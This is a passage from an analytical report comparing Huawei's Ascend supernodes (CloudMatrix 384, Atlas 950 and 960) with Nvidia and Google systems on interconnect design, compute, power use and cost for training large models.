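The totals usually quoted for a 910C package are about twice as high, at up to 400 GB/s in each direction. The table almost certainly gives the speed of a single die, since its first row is for the two dies in one package. Two dies together would then reach 340 GB/s within a server and 300 GB/s between servers. A total of about 350 GB/s is therefore close to what a package achieves in practice within a server, and 400 GB/s is its rated speed.

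The difference changes the earlier comparison of tensor-parallel groups, which assumed 390 GB/s. At 300 GB/s, the group of 25 slow chips, which spans several servers, would spend 2.6 times as long on communication as on arithmetic in the forward pass, instead of twice as long. The group of eight slow chips fits in one server, and its ratio of communication to arithmetic time rises only from 0.65 to 0.75. Nvidia's links also fall short of their rating in practice, so the gap between fast and slow chips is probably smaller than this correction implies.

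In StrataCL's table, transfers between servers have 12 per cent less bandwidth than transfers within a server and take 1.4 microseconds longer. Both figures exceed the upper limits given by Zuo and colleagues, 3 per cent and 1 microsecond. The penalty is still modest for a network of 48 servers, but programs can't treat distant memory as if it were local, because each die reads its own HBM at 1.6 TB/s, more than ten times as fast as it can read from another server.

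The size of a transfer determines whether latency or bandwidth matters more. In a model with a hidden width of 7,168, one token occupies 14 KB in BF16. Sending it at 150 GB/s takes about 0.1 microseconds, but latency adds 2.1 microseconds. If a chip fetched tokens one at a time, its link would be idle about 95 per cent of the time. To keep the link busy, the chip must have many requests under way at once, totalling about 315 KB. For a 100 MB block, latency is negligible, and fetching the block from another server takes only about 13 per cent longer than fetching it from the same server.

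### Direct access and messages

Clusters without a shared address space usually rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of different machines. Before a card can access a buffer, software has to register the buffer by fixing its location in memory, setting up the mappings, creating an access key, and sending the key and the address to every partner. Hu and colleagues note that registration can take several milliseconds.

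Communication libraries avoid repeating this work by keeping their own registered buffers and copying data in and out of them. In an all-gather, for example, every die receives the data from all the others. If 32 dies contribute 8 MB each, a die first copies its 8 MB into the library's buffer and later copies 256 MB out of it. The copying hardly matters on a slow network, but UnifiedBus is fast enough that the delay becomes noticeable. Hu and colleagues found that, on 32 dies, removing the copies raised the bandwidth of Huawei's standard library by more than 30 per cent for all transfers above 8 MB.

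UnifiedBus simplifies registration because a chip only has to add the remote memory to its page table. In StrataCL's tests, registration was about nine times as fast as with RDMA. It still takes longer in larger groups because each die must map its partners' buffers one at a time. StrataCL therefore registers memory in the background as soon as a program allocates it. In StrataCL's test of a system that served a language model, at least 2.6 seconds passed between allocation and first use, which was plenty of time for registration. The library also gives each buffer the same virtual address on every chip, so programs don't have to translate addresses before a read.

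Direct reads can also reduce the number of rounds in an exchange. On ordinary networks, chips often pass data around a ring, which avoids congestion but makes each chip wait for its neighbour in every round. For transfers of 64 KB, waiting took up about 77 per cent of the ring's time. Letting every die read from all the others at once was up to 4.5 times as fast. Above 16 MB the ring was faster, because the simultaneous reads congested the links. Direct reads therefore help more with small, frequent exchanges, such as those between experts, than with the large transfers needed to sum gradients.

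Zuo and colleagues tested the exchange that sends tokens to experts. With 128 tokens per die, it took 116 microseconds across 8 dies and 152 microseconds across 256. Each die's achieved bandwidth fell from 71 to 54 GB/s, which they attribute to a bottleneck in the current implementation. For the Atlas 950, 智东西's *打破“算力存储通信”三堵墙，昇腾超节点给出十万亿大模型训推“最优解* (2026), a promotional article, reports that a 1 KB exchange between experts now takes 8.6 microseconds instead of 70. The article doesn't describe the test, but one would expect the improvement in this kind of transfer.

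Direct access takes vector cores away from calculation. To reach 95 per cent of peak bandwidth, a die had to use 24 of its 48 vector cores to issue reads and writes. StrataCL can hand the transfers to the DMA engines instead, which frees nearly all of the cores but makes the transfers about 9 per cent slower. In end-to-end tests, the library as a whole sped up training steps by a factor of up to 1.4.

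A broken link is also more dangerous when cores read data directly. An RDMA card can resend a lost message while the processor does other work, but a core that has issued a direct read may be stuck until the answer arrives. In slides for the August 2025 Hot Chips conference, Liao and colleagues warn that an optical link that flickers for more than 100 milliseconds can cause the waiting chip to fail. UnifiedBus therefore has each link resend its own lost data, and Huawei adds spare optical lanes and pairs of modules that can take over from each other.

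### The network between supernodes

The shared address space ends at the edge of the supernode. Each die has a separate interface to a second network for reaching other CloudMatrix 384s. This network connects only the accelerators and uses RoCE, a form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet. Hu and colleagues say RDMA's effective bandwidth is typically tens of gigabytes per second. Traffic between supernodes also requires the registration and messages that UnifiedBus avoids within each one. A third network, also Ethernet, links the servers to storage, management software and the rest of the data centre.

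UnifiedBus could also have carried the traffic between supernodes, but Zuo and colleagues explain that Huawei chose RoCE so that existing software would work immediately. For the Atlas 950 and 960, customers can choose between RoCE and UBoE, which runs UnifiedBus over Ethernet switches. Xu recommends UBoE, saying that it has lower latency and needs fewer switches and optical modules.

### UB-Mesh

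CloudMatrix 384 uses a Clos network, in which switches give every chip full bandwidth to every other chip. This design becomes very expensive for thousands of chips. Liao and colleagues' UB-Mesh paper proposes a cheaper layout for up to 8,192 chips. Because neighbouring chips exchange most of the data in training, UB-Mesh has many direct links between nearby chips and few between distant ones.

A board holds eight chips, and each has a direct electrical link to the other seven. A rack holds eight boards, and each chip also has a link to the chip in the same position on each of the other seven boards, which gives it 14 direct neighbours. It can reach the remaining 49 chips in the rack in two hops, because the chips forward each other's data. This layout needs 448 links, whereas joining every pair directly would take 2,016.

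The next level connects racks in the same pattern. Sixteen racks stand in a four-by-four grid, and electrical cables of about 10 metres connect each rack to the others in its row and column, forming a pod of 1,024 chips. Large switches and optical links then join up to eight pods. Liao and colleagues estimate that 94 per cent of the cables in such a network would be electrical and 6 per cent optical.

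Any two chips have so few direct links between them that always taking the shortest path would leave much of the network idle. UB-Mesh therefore spreads traffic over several paths, including detours through other chips. Each rack also has a spare 65th chip, connected to the other 64 through small switches. If one of the 64 fails, the spare takes over its work, and traffic to the spare needs an extra hop through a switch.

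The paper reports that UB-Mesh needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules than a full Clos network. The network's share of the system's purchase cost falls from 67 to 20 per cent. If the other components cost the same in both designs, the UB-Mesh network costs about one-eighth as much as the Clos network. The Hot Chips slides give a smaller reduction, to one-fifth. The whole system would cost 2.46 times as much to buy with a Clos network as with UB-Mesh, and training on UB-Mesh would run at 93 to 96 per cent of the Clos system's speed.

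No one has published a test of these figures on a cluster of this size. The speeds come from Huawei's own simulator, which the team aligned with prototype hardware, and the simulated models include a guess at the design of GPT-4. The prices are also Huawei's estimates. The baseline, a Clos network that gives every chip full bandwidth at every distance, is the most expensive alternative. Against a design that uses a mesh inside each rack and switches between racks, the saving in purchase cost appears to be only a factor of 1.18.

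The Hot Chips slides also show this hybrid design, presenting it as a real-life example with 8,192 chips in 128 racks, which are connected by optical links through a single layer of switches. The hybrid would keep most of the claimed saving, because that saving comes from the cheap electrical links within each rack.

### The Atlas 950 as announced and as sold

In September 2025 Xu announced the Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, for delivery in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei was still advertising that number in March, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 and TaiShan 950 SuperPoD at MWC Barcelona 2026*. The first machine it showed publicly, in July 2026, had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. In its coverage of the July event, 凤凰网 first gave the maximum as 8,192 chips, in *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), and three days later as 1,024, in *WAIC最安静的展品，和750个轰鸣的机房*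 (2026).

Huawei's product page offers only two sizes, 64 and 1,024 chips. Xinhua (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, also gives 1,024 as the maximum for this generation. Nobody appears to have reported a larger installation. The chips on sale also fall short of the announcement:

| | Announced in 2025 | On sale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supernode | 8,192 chips | 1,024 chips |
| FP8 speed per supernode | 8 EFLOP/s | up to 1 EFLOP/s |
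| FP8 speed per chip | 1 PFLOP/s | 0.92 PFLOP/s |
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Link bandwidth per chip, both directions together | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |

The lower bandwidth is consistent with the article by 智东西, which reports a 2.1-fold increase over the previous generation, not the 2.5-fold increase Xu had promised. The 16-bit speed on the product page works out to 0.49 PFLOP/s per chip, less than the 0.78 PFLOP/s of a 910C package. A laboratory therefore gains arithmetic speed from the new chip only if it can train in FP8 or a narrower format.

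The eightfold cut in supernode size is a smaller setback for training than it sounds, because a supernode of 1,024 chips still easily holds a tensor-parallel group of 8 to 64 chips, or the group of about 200 slow chips that would match the experts on an Nvidia rack. A cluster of 524,288 chips would have 512 supernodes instead of 64, so more of its gradient traffic would have to cross the slower network between them, which is usually tolerable.

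The reduction in memory could matter more. A supernode now has about 98 TB of HBM, a twelfth of what Huawei announced. At 16 bytes per parameter, this is enough to train a model with about 6 trillion parameters, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. A 10-trillion-parameter model, the size Huawei mentions in its marketing, would have to span at least two supernodes or keep some of its data in the slower memory attached to the CPUs.

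The machine broadly follows the hybrid design. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, describes electrical connections inside each cabinet, where the boards plug directly into each other, and optical links and switches between cabinets. Each cabinet has 64 chips, as in a UB-Mesh rack, but the product page lists no spare. According to 智东西, a full supernode contains more than 1,300 UB chips and more than 4,000 optical modules. 陶 and 凤凰网 both give a round-trip latency of 3 microseconds. Xu had promised 2.1 microseconds but did not say whether that was one-way or round-trip, so it is unclear whether the machine meets that target.

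### The two versions of the Atlas 960

In 2025, Xu announced the Atlas 960, planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 with up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets and a rating of 30 EFLOP/s in FP8. In September 2026, Wang Tao presented a machine with up to 4,096 chips and a rating of 8 EFLOP/s. Huawei calls it the Atlas 960E in its English press release (newswit, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD*, 2026).

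Some reports mixed two cluster sizes. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, wrote that Huawei had presented a system of 15,488 chips, but a few lines later that the new technology joins up to 4,000 processors in one SuperPoD. The headline of Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, also refers to clusters of 15,488 chips.

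Both versions come to about 1.95 PFLOP/s per chip, so Huawei has changed the size of the supernode, not the chip's rated performance. It is unclear whether Huawei still plans the larger version. The smaller one matches the compute originally promised for a single Atlas 950, with half as many chips. It also has 1 PB of HBM, enough for a model of 10 trillion parameters. The chip it depends on is ahead of schedule. TechNode reports that Huawei plans to release the training version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027.

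Customers can build larger clusters by joining several of these supernodes over UnifiedBus or RoCE. 凤凰网's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026) gives a maximum of 512,000 chips with two layers of switches and 1 million with a more complex layout.

### Near-packaged optics

Optical links need a device at each end that converts electrical signals into light and back. Usually this is a module that plugs into the edge of the equipment, so the signal first crosses the circuit board in copper. At high speeds, copper weakens the signal even over this short distance, and restoring it takes power and adds delay. In near-packaged optics (NPO), the converter sits on the board a few centimetres from the chip. It remains a separate part, so it is easier to replace than in co-packaged optics, where the converter shares a package with the chip.

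Huawei's converter, Hi-ONE, has 36 optical channels and its own laser, according to a company press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry’s First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026). Huawei says competing designs need an external light source. The release gives the total capacity as 7.2 terabytes per second, but this must be a mistake for terabits, the unit used in newswit's version. A total of 7.2 terabits per second would give each channel 200 gigabits per second, a normal speed for current optical links.

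One Hi-ONE therefore has the capacity of nine conventional 800-gigabit-per-second modules. The Atlas 960E has 5,500 Hi-ONE units. TechNode reports that they replace 40,000 conventional modules, while Huawei's press releases and 凤凰网 say 48,000. The higher figure fits better, since 5,500 units have the capacity of 49,500 conventional modules.

Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kilowatts per supernode and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. Customers will not be able to check either claim until the first Atlas 960E machines are running.

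## How do Huawei's systems compare with Nvidia's, per chip, per system and per watt?

The Ascend 910C has about a third of the speed of the Nvidia GPU it competes with, yet CloudMatrix 384 is faster than the Nvidia system of the same generation. That system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in one rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that having five times as many chips more than makes up for the slower chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on their work, gives the figures in full:

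| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| BF16 peak per accelerator | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 0.31 |
| BF16 peak, whole system | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| HBM | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-out bandwidth, one way | 19.2 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 5.3 |
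| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

CloudMatrix 384 has more total compute, memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's system, but it delivers only 19 PFLOP/s per rack, against 180 for Nvidia's. It also needs 2.3 times as much power per unit of arithmetic, though only 1.1 times as much per terabyte of memory. Counting each chip's share of the switches and other equipment, an Ascend package draws less power than a Blackwell GPU (1.5 kW against 2.0 kW), but it does much less arithmetic.

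System totals are a poor basis for comparison because each maker chooses how many chips to put in a system. Two NVL72 racks would reach 360 PFLOP/s on 290 kW, more compute than CloudMatrix 384 on about half the power. They would form two scale-up domains instead of one, but in training this matters only for data exchanges that need the fastest links.

The figures for the power gap are all analysts' estimates, not measurements, and they disagree. Patel and colleagues say that CloudMatrix 384 uses 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. Dividing that by its 1.67-fold lead in compute gives 2.5 times the power per FLOP, the figure in their text, while the 3.9-fold difference in the table gives 2.3 times. If both versions assume 559 kW for Huawei, the 4.1-fold figure implies about 136 kW for Nvidia's rack instead of 145 kW, so the disagreement may well be about the power Nvidia's rack uses.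 The subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article gives 2.6 times the power per FLOP, which would need a 129 kW Nvidia rack or could come from rounding the lead in compute down to 1.6.

### The Atlas 950 and Vera Rubin

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was in full production by late 2026. Nvidia marks which of its ratings are dense, meaning they don't count skipped zeros, and the table uses only Nvidia's dense ratings. Huawei doesn't say whether its ratings are dense. If they aren't, its chips would be slower than the table suggests.

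| | Atlas 950, largest size on sale | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,024 | 72 | 14 |
| FP8 peak per accelerator | 0.92 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 0.05 |
| FP8 peak, whole system | 941 PFLOP/s | 1,260 PFLOP/s | 0.75 |
| BF16 peak, whole system | 498 PFLOP/s | 288 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| HBM | 98 TB | 20.7 TB | 4.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,096 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 2.9 |
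| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 1,720 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 8.0 |
| Compute racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Power | about 1,600 kW | 227 kW | 7 |

In FP8, one Nvidia rack is now faster than the largest Atlas 950 supernode that Huawei sells. In September 2025, Xu had promised that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the "NVL144", an earlier name for the same Nvidia rack. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that Nvidia had at first counted the two dies in each package separately. Most of the reversal comes from Huawei cutting the supernode to an eighth of its size.

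A single Huawei scale-up domain can also no longer match an Nvidia rack. CloudMatrix 384 was large enough to match a Blackwell rack, but matching the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack in FP8 takes about 1,370 Ascend 950DT chips, more than one Atlas 950 holds. The shortfall is in compute, since the Atlas 950 has eight times the Vera Rubin rack's total link bandwidth.

The power figures are less certain than the rest. Huawei gives about 100 kW for each cabinet of 64 chips. The Nvidia figure comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack. On these numbers, the Atlas 950 needs 1.70 W per TFLOP/s in FP8, 9.4 times the 0.18 W for Nvidia's rack. Nvidia's own plan for a 100 MW data centre has 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kW each, while Supermicro allows 5 MW for a block of 1,152, or 4.3 kW each. Using those figures instead puts the ratio between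 7 and 12. Operators can also choose to run each GPU at up to 1,800 W or 2,300 W, according to Chu and colleagues. The higher setting raises the rack's power by 20 per cent and its speed by much less.

The gap is only about 4 times in BF16. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix units only for FP8 and FP4, so Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in those formats but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. A lab that can't train stably in FP8 would therefore gain much less from Rubin.

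Both makers have also lowered their specifications since announcing these systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU in January 2026, but Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB/s. Chu and colleagues warned in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach the target.

Wrong labels can distort the comparison far more than this. Wccftech's *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Atlas 950 & 960 SuperPoD AI Servers* lists the 8,192-chip version of the Atlas 950 at 16 EFLOP/s in FP16, but Xu gave that figure for FP4. In FP16, it would mean 2 PFLOP/s per chip, which is four times the real 16-bit speed and not far below that of a Blackwell GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* puts Huawei at a disadvantage in a subtler way. It compares the planned cluster of 524,288 chips, at 1 ZFLOP/s (10²¹ FLOP/s)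 in FP4, with an Oracle cluster of 131,072 Blackwell GPUs at 2.4 ZFLOP/s. The Oracle figure works out to 18 PFLOP/s per GPU, but Chu and colleagues give Blackwell's dense speed as 10 PFLOP/s. The Oracle figure almost certainly includes operations on zeros that the chip skips, and without them the two clusters would be close to equal on paper.

### How many Ascend chips replace one Nvidia GPU?

In BF16 the exchange rate stayed near three for two generations. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Ascend 910B as a third as fast as Nvidia's H100. It adds that the gap between Chinese and Western chips had been about tenfold in 2018, so Chinese designers had been catching up. The newest pair of chips breaks this pattern:

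| Chips | Both in BF16 | Each in its fastest format down to 8 bits for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and H100 | about 3 | about 6 |
| Ascend 910C and Blackwell | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Ascend 950DT and Rubin | 8.2 | 19 |

In the first two rows, the last column compares Nvidia's FP8 speed with Huawei's BF16 speed, because the older Ascend chips have no native FP8. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C in INT8 instead. Converting a trained model to 8-bit integers is much easier than training one in them, so a lab with 910C chips would normally train in BF16.

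Huawei's new chip is partly responsible for the jump. Tech Buzz China equates 16,000 Ascend 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell GPUs, or about three Ascends per GPU, but gives a ratio of 4.5 to 5.1 per GPU for the 950 series. In 16-bit formats, it therefore takes more of the newer Ascends to match the same Nvidia GPU. In FP8, the newer Ascend has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI.

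Others expected the ratio to rise. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject in the US government, put the ratio between the two companies' best chips at about four and said their roadmaps implied it would increase by a factor of six or seven within two years. Epoch AI projects a ratio of about 17.5. Dividing Rubin's rating by the 1 PFLOP/s that Huawei originally announced for the 950 gives the same number, and using the rating of the slightly slower chip on sale gives 19.

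The ratio will probably fall for a while when Huawei releases the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, planned for early 2027. Each Ascend 960 would deliver 1.95 PFLOP/s in FP8, so nine would match one Rubin GPU. But Nvidia also plans a successor for 2027, and Huawei does not plan the next doubling, with the Ascend 970, until the end of 2028. The ratio therefore shifts with each launch, and a comparison made just after a launch favors the company that released the new chip.

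### Where the extra power goes

Most of the power goes into the chips. Smaller transistors need less energy per operation. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 910C in the 7-nanometre class. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre-class process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one.

CloudMatrix 384 has 6,912 optical modules, which Tom's Hardware describes as 800-gigabit and Patel and colleagues describe as 400-gigabit. The lower figure fits the bandwidth, because seven 400-gigabit modules per chip carry exactly the 2.8 terabits per second in the Tom's Hardware tables. Seven more per chip at the switch end bring the total to the 14 per chip that Patel and colleagues report. That accounts for 5,376 modules, and the remaining 1,536 presumably serve the scale-out network.

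The power saving that newswit reports for the Atlas 960E works out to about 11.5 W for each conventional module replaced. At that rate, the modules in CloudMatrix 384 would use roughly 80 kW, or 14 per cent of the system's total power. This estimate is probably too high, since they carry half as much data and lack the signal-processing chip. Even if they used no power, CloudMatrix 384 would still need twice as much power per FLOP as Nvidia's rack.

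Huawei's system also needs more hardware around its processors for the same amount of compute, which widens the efficiency gap. CloudMatrix 384 has 448 switch chips, 192 CPUs and 3,072 stacks of HBM. The GB200 NVL72 has 60 per cent of the compute, with 18 switch chips, 36 CPUs and 576 stacks of HBM. The parts differ in size and speed, so these counts cannot be converted directly into watts.

### What the electricity costs

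A watt is a joule per second, so 1.86 W per TFLOP/s means 1.86 joules for every trillion operations at full speed. At an MFU of 40 per cent, the chips need two and a half times as much energy for each useful operation. For the run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used as an example earlier, CloudMatrix 384 would therefore consume about 4,300 MWh. Cooling adds to this. In a press release, AAP's *Huawei Cloud*, the company gives a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 for its liquid-cooled data centres, which means that the whole site uses 10 per cent more power than the computers alone. Tom's Hardware reports electricity prices as low as $56 per MWh in some Chinese regions. The four systems then compare as follows:

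| System and format | Power per TFLOP/s | Electricity for the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, BF16 | 1.86 W | 4,700 MWh | $265,000 |
| GB200 NVL72, BF16 | 0.81 W | 2,050 MWh | $115,000 |
| Atlas 950, FP8 | 1.70 W | 4,300 MWh | $242,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, FP8 | 0.18 W | 460 MWh | $26,000 |

The table assumes the same MFU and cooling for every system, but real clusters will differ. At $90.70 per MWh, the Chinese average for 2022, the cost in the first row would rise to $430,000. Moving from CloudMatrix 384 in BF16 to the Atlas 950 in FP8 cuts a Chinese lab's electricity use by less than a tenth, while the equivalent move from Blackwell to Rubin cuts an American lab's by almost four-fifths.

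These sums are small for a company that trains large models. For a run 30 times as large, at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Atlas 950 would cost about $6.5 million more in electricity than Vera Rubin. Running one Ascend 950DT for a year takes about $840 of electricity, but replacing one GPU with 19 of them raises the annual bill from $1,700 to $16,000.

### Is power a constraint in China?

Patel and colleagues write that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Their evidence is that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. That is well over 1,000 GW, or an average of at least 70 GW a year. A million Atlas 950 chips with their cooling would need about 1.7 GW, or 2.4 per cent of one year's additions. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, but even if new plants averaged a quarter of their rated output,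 the share would be about 10 per cent. For the country as a whole, the claim holds up unless Huawei can make many millions of chips a year.

The argument from national power capacity is less convincing for a single site. Based on Huawei's current power figure for its cabinets, Xu's cluster of 524,288 chips would draw about 820 MW, or 900 MW with cooling, which is nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With the chips now on sale, the cluster would be rated at 482 EFLOP/s in FP8. Nvidia could match that with 382 racks and 87 MW. National capacity does not guarantee that a grid operator can deliver 900 MW to one location, and the regions with the cheapest electricity may be far from existing data centres. A laboratory can divide a run between sites, but its gradients then have to cross a much slower network.

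Huawei's engineers evidently still care about power. They claim to save 550 kW in the Atlas 960E, or 134 W per chip, which is about 9 per cent of what an Atlas 950 chip draws when its share of the cabinet's power is included. At $56 per MWh, this would save only about $270,000 a year for the whole machine, so having less heat and fewer parts that can fail is probably worth more.

### Floor space and price

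Xu said that the original 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would occupy 1,000 square metres. Its 160 cabinets would each take up a little over 6 square metres, including the space between them. The full cluster of 64 such supernodes would cover 64,000 square metres, before power and cooling plants. At the same area per cabinet, and with a second rack for cables and switches beside each compute rack, the equivalent Nvidia machine would need less than 5,000 square metres. The larger floor area adds to the cost of land and buildings, but it affects the network more, since cabinets spread over such a distance can't all use copper cables.

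Little public information is available on prices. Uko (2026), in *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market with new Atlas*, reports a claim of triple the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at a quarter of the cost. Huawei's exact performance figure is 2.87 times, for the Ascend 950PR. Together, these figures would mean about 11 times as much inference per dollar. But Nvidia slowed the H20 down to comply with US export rules, and inference places different demands on a chip than training does. The claim therefore doesn't show how the cost of training on an Atlas 950 compares with the cost on Vera Rubin.

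Based on the specifications, a full Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips would have to cost no more than three-quarters as much as one Vera Rubin rack to match it on purchase cost per unit of FP8 speed. The CloudMatrix 384 could have cost 1.7 times as much as a GB200 rack and still matched it on purchase cost per unit of BF16 speed. In a comparison that predates Rubin, Epoch AI writes that Chinese chips have historically been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities. Chinese laboratories that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best systems may be willing to pay much more for the same speed.

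### The 256-GPU system that Nvidia shelved

In 2022 Nvidia announced a machine much like CloudMatrix 384. The DGX H100 NVL256, code-named Ranger, would have joined 256 GPUs through optical links and two levels of switches. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia decided not to produce it because the optical modules and the second level of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

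Nvidia's later NVL72 uses copper inside one rack. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Nvidia's hardware, counts 5,000 copper cables totaling two miles. Copper needs no conversion to light and back, but Xu says that at these speeds it can connect two cabinets at most. Nvidia therefore limited the size of the domain and relied on faster chips to raise its total compute. At about 1 PFLOP/s per H100 in BF16, the 256-GPU machine would have reached about 256 PFLOP/s. The first NVL72 reached 180 PFLOP/s, and Vera Rubin reaches 288, also with 72 GPUs in a single rack.

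Huawei could not wait for faster chips as Nvidia did, so it accepted drawbacks that Nvidia avoided. It has been reducing them since. Using copper links inside each cabinet cut the number of optical modules per chip from 18 in the CloudMatrix 384 to about 4 in the Atlas 950.

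## What do Google's and Amazon's clusters show about training on slower chips?

Google and Amazon can buy Nvidia's fastest chips, yet both also run large clusters of slower chips of their own design. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Amazon's. Their experience is evidence on whether slower chips can train frontier models at all. Whether Huawei's chips can do so depends on how much Huawei has in common with Google and Amazon.

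### Google's torus and optical switches

Google's TPUs need no switch chips between them. Each TPU contains a router and, since the TPU v4, has six links, two along each axis of a three-dimensional grid. Links also join the two ends of every row, which makes the grid a torus. Data for a distant chip pass through the routers of the chips in between. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, the longest trip takes 24 steps, eight along each axis.

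Google builds the torus from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, as Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) explain in *TPU v4*. Each cube fills a rack, where copper cables join its 64 chips. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outward optical links. These links run to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. Google sets the mirrors once for each training job. If part of a cube fails, the operator can turn the mirrors to replace it with a healthy cube from anywhere in the machine, and the torus keeps its shape.

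Every four TPUs depend on one host computer, so a group of 1,024 chips needs 256 hosts. If each host works 99 per cent of the time, all 256 work at once only 8 per cent of the time. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that, with the optical switches, a machine of 4,096 chips can still keep three such groups running and hold the last quarter of its chips as spares. The optical network accounts for less than 5 per cent of the machine's cost and less than 3 per cent of its power.

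The drawback of a torus is its low bandwidth over long distances. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pod (Google's term for a scale-up domain) of 9,216 chips from the 2025 Ironwood generation. The links between the pod's two halves carry 77 TB/s in each direction. CloudMatrix 384 has about 67 TB/s between its halves with only 384 chips, which is 21 times as much per chip. Summing gradients around rings of neighbours needs little of this bandwidth, but the all-to-alls of expert parallelism need a lot. Google can ease the shortage by rewiring some links between cubes in a twisted pattern, which raised all-to-all throughput by a factor of 1.63 on 128 chips.

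TPUs also can't read each other's memory directly; they can only write to it. Google trained Gemini without the direct reads or long-distance bandwidth of Huawei's clusters, so frontier training requires neither.

### The chips that trained Gemini

Two Google reports, *Gemini* (2023) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), name three TPU generations. The v5e and H100 speeds below follow from the hardware list in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

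| TPU | Model | BF16 peak | Chips per pod | Nvidia chip of the period | Nvidia ÷ Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | Gemini 1.0 | 0.275 PFLOP/s | 4,096 | A100, 0.312 PFLOP/s | 1.1 |
| v5e | Gemini 1.0 | 0.197 PFLOP/s | 256 | H100, 0.99 PFLOP/s | 5.0 |
| v5p | Gemini 2.5 | 0.459 PFLOP/s | 8,960 | H100, 0.99 PFLOP/s | 2.2 |

Google's TPU v4 had a lower rated speed than the A100 but trained models faster. In published results of the MLPerf benchmark on about 4,000 chips each, it was 15 per cent faster at training the language model BERT and 67 per cent faster at training the image classifier ResNet. The A100's rating assumes its highest clock speed, but Google's engineers measured it running BERT at about 9 per cent below that, because its software caps power use. On 64 chips, the A100 also drew 1.9 times as much power as the TPU for BERT and 1.3 times as much for ResNet. The A100 did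 have more memory, 80 GB against the TPU's 32 GB, and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. BERT and ResNet are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

The v5p is a better test because it had less than half the speed of an H100. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several full pods in more than one data centre. The pods worked in data parallel, so only gradients had to travel between them. Two pods, the minimum for "several", would hold 17,920 chips with a combined peak of 8.2 EFLOP/s. That matches the peak of about 8,300 H100s, or of 27 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, a small fraction of the number Huawei has deployed.

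The published utilisation figures are older. In 2023 Jouppi and colleagues reported that large language models on the TPU v4 averaged about 60 per cent of peak. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, sustained 57.8 per cent for 50 days. That figure includes recomputation, so PaLM's model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which excludes it, was lower. The Gemini reports instead give the share of time spent on useful training, which was 97 per cent for the largest Gemini 1.0 run and 93.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5.

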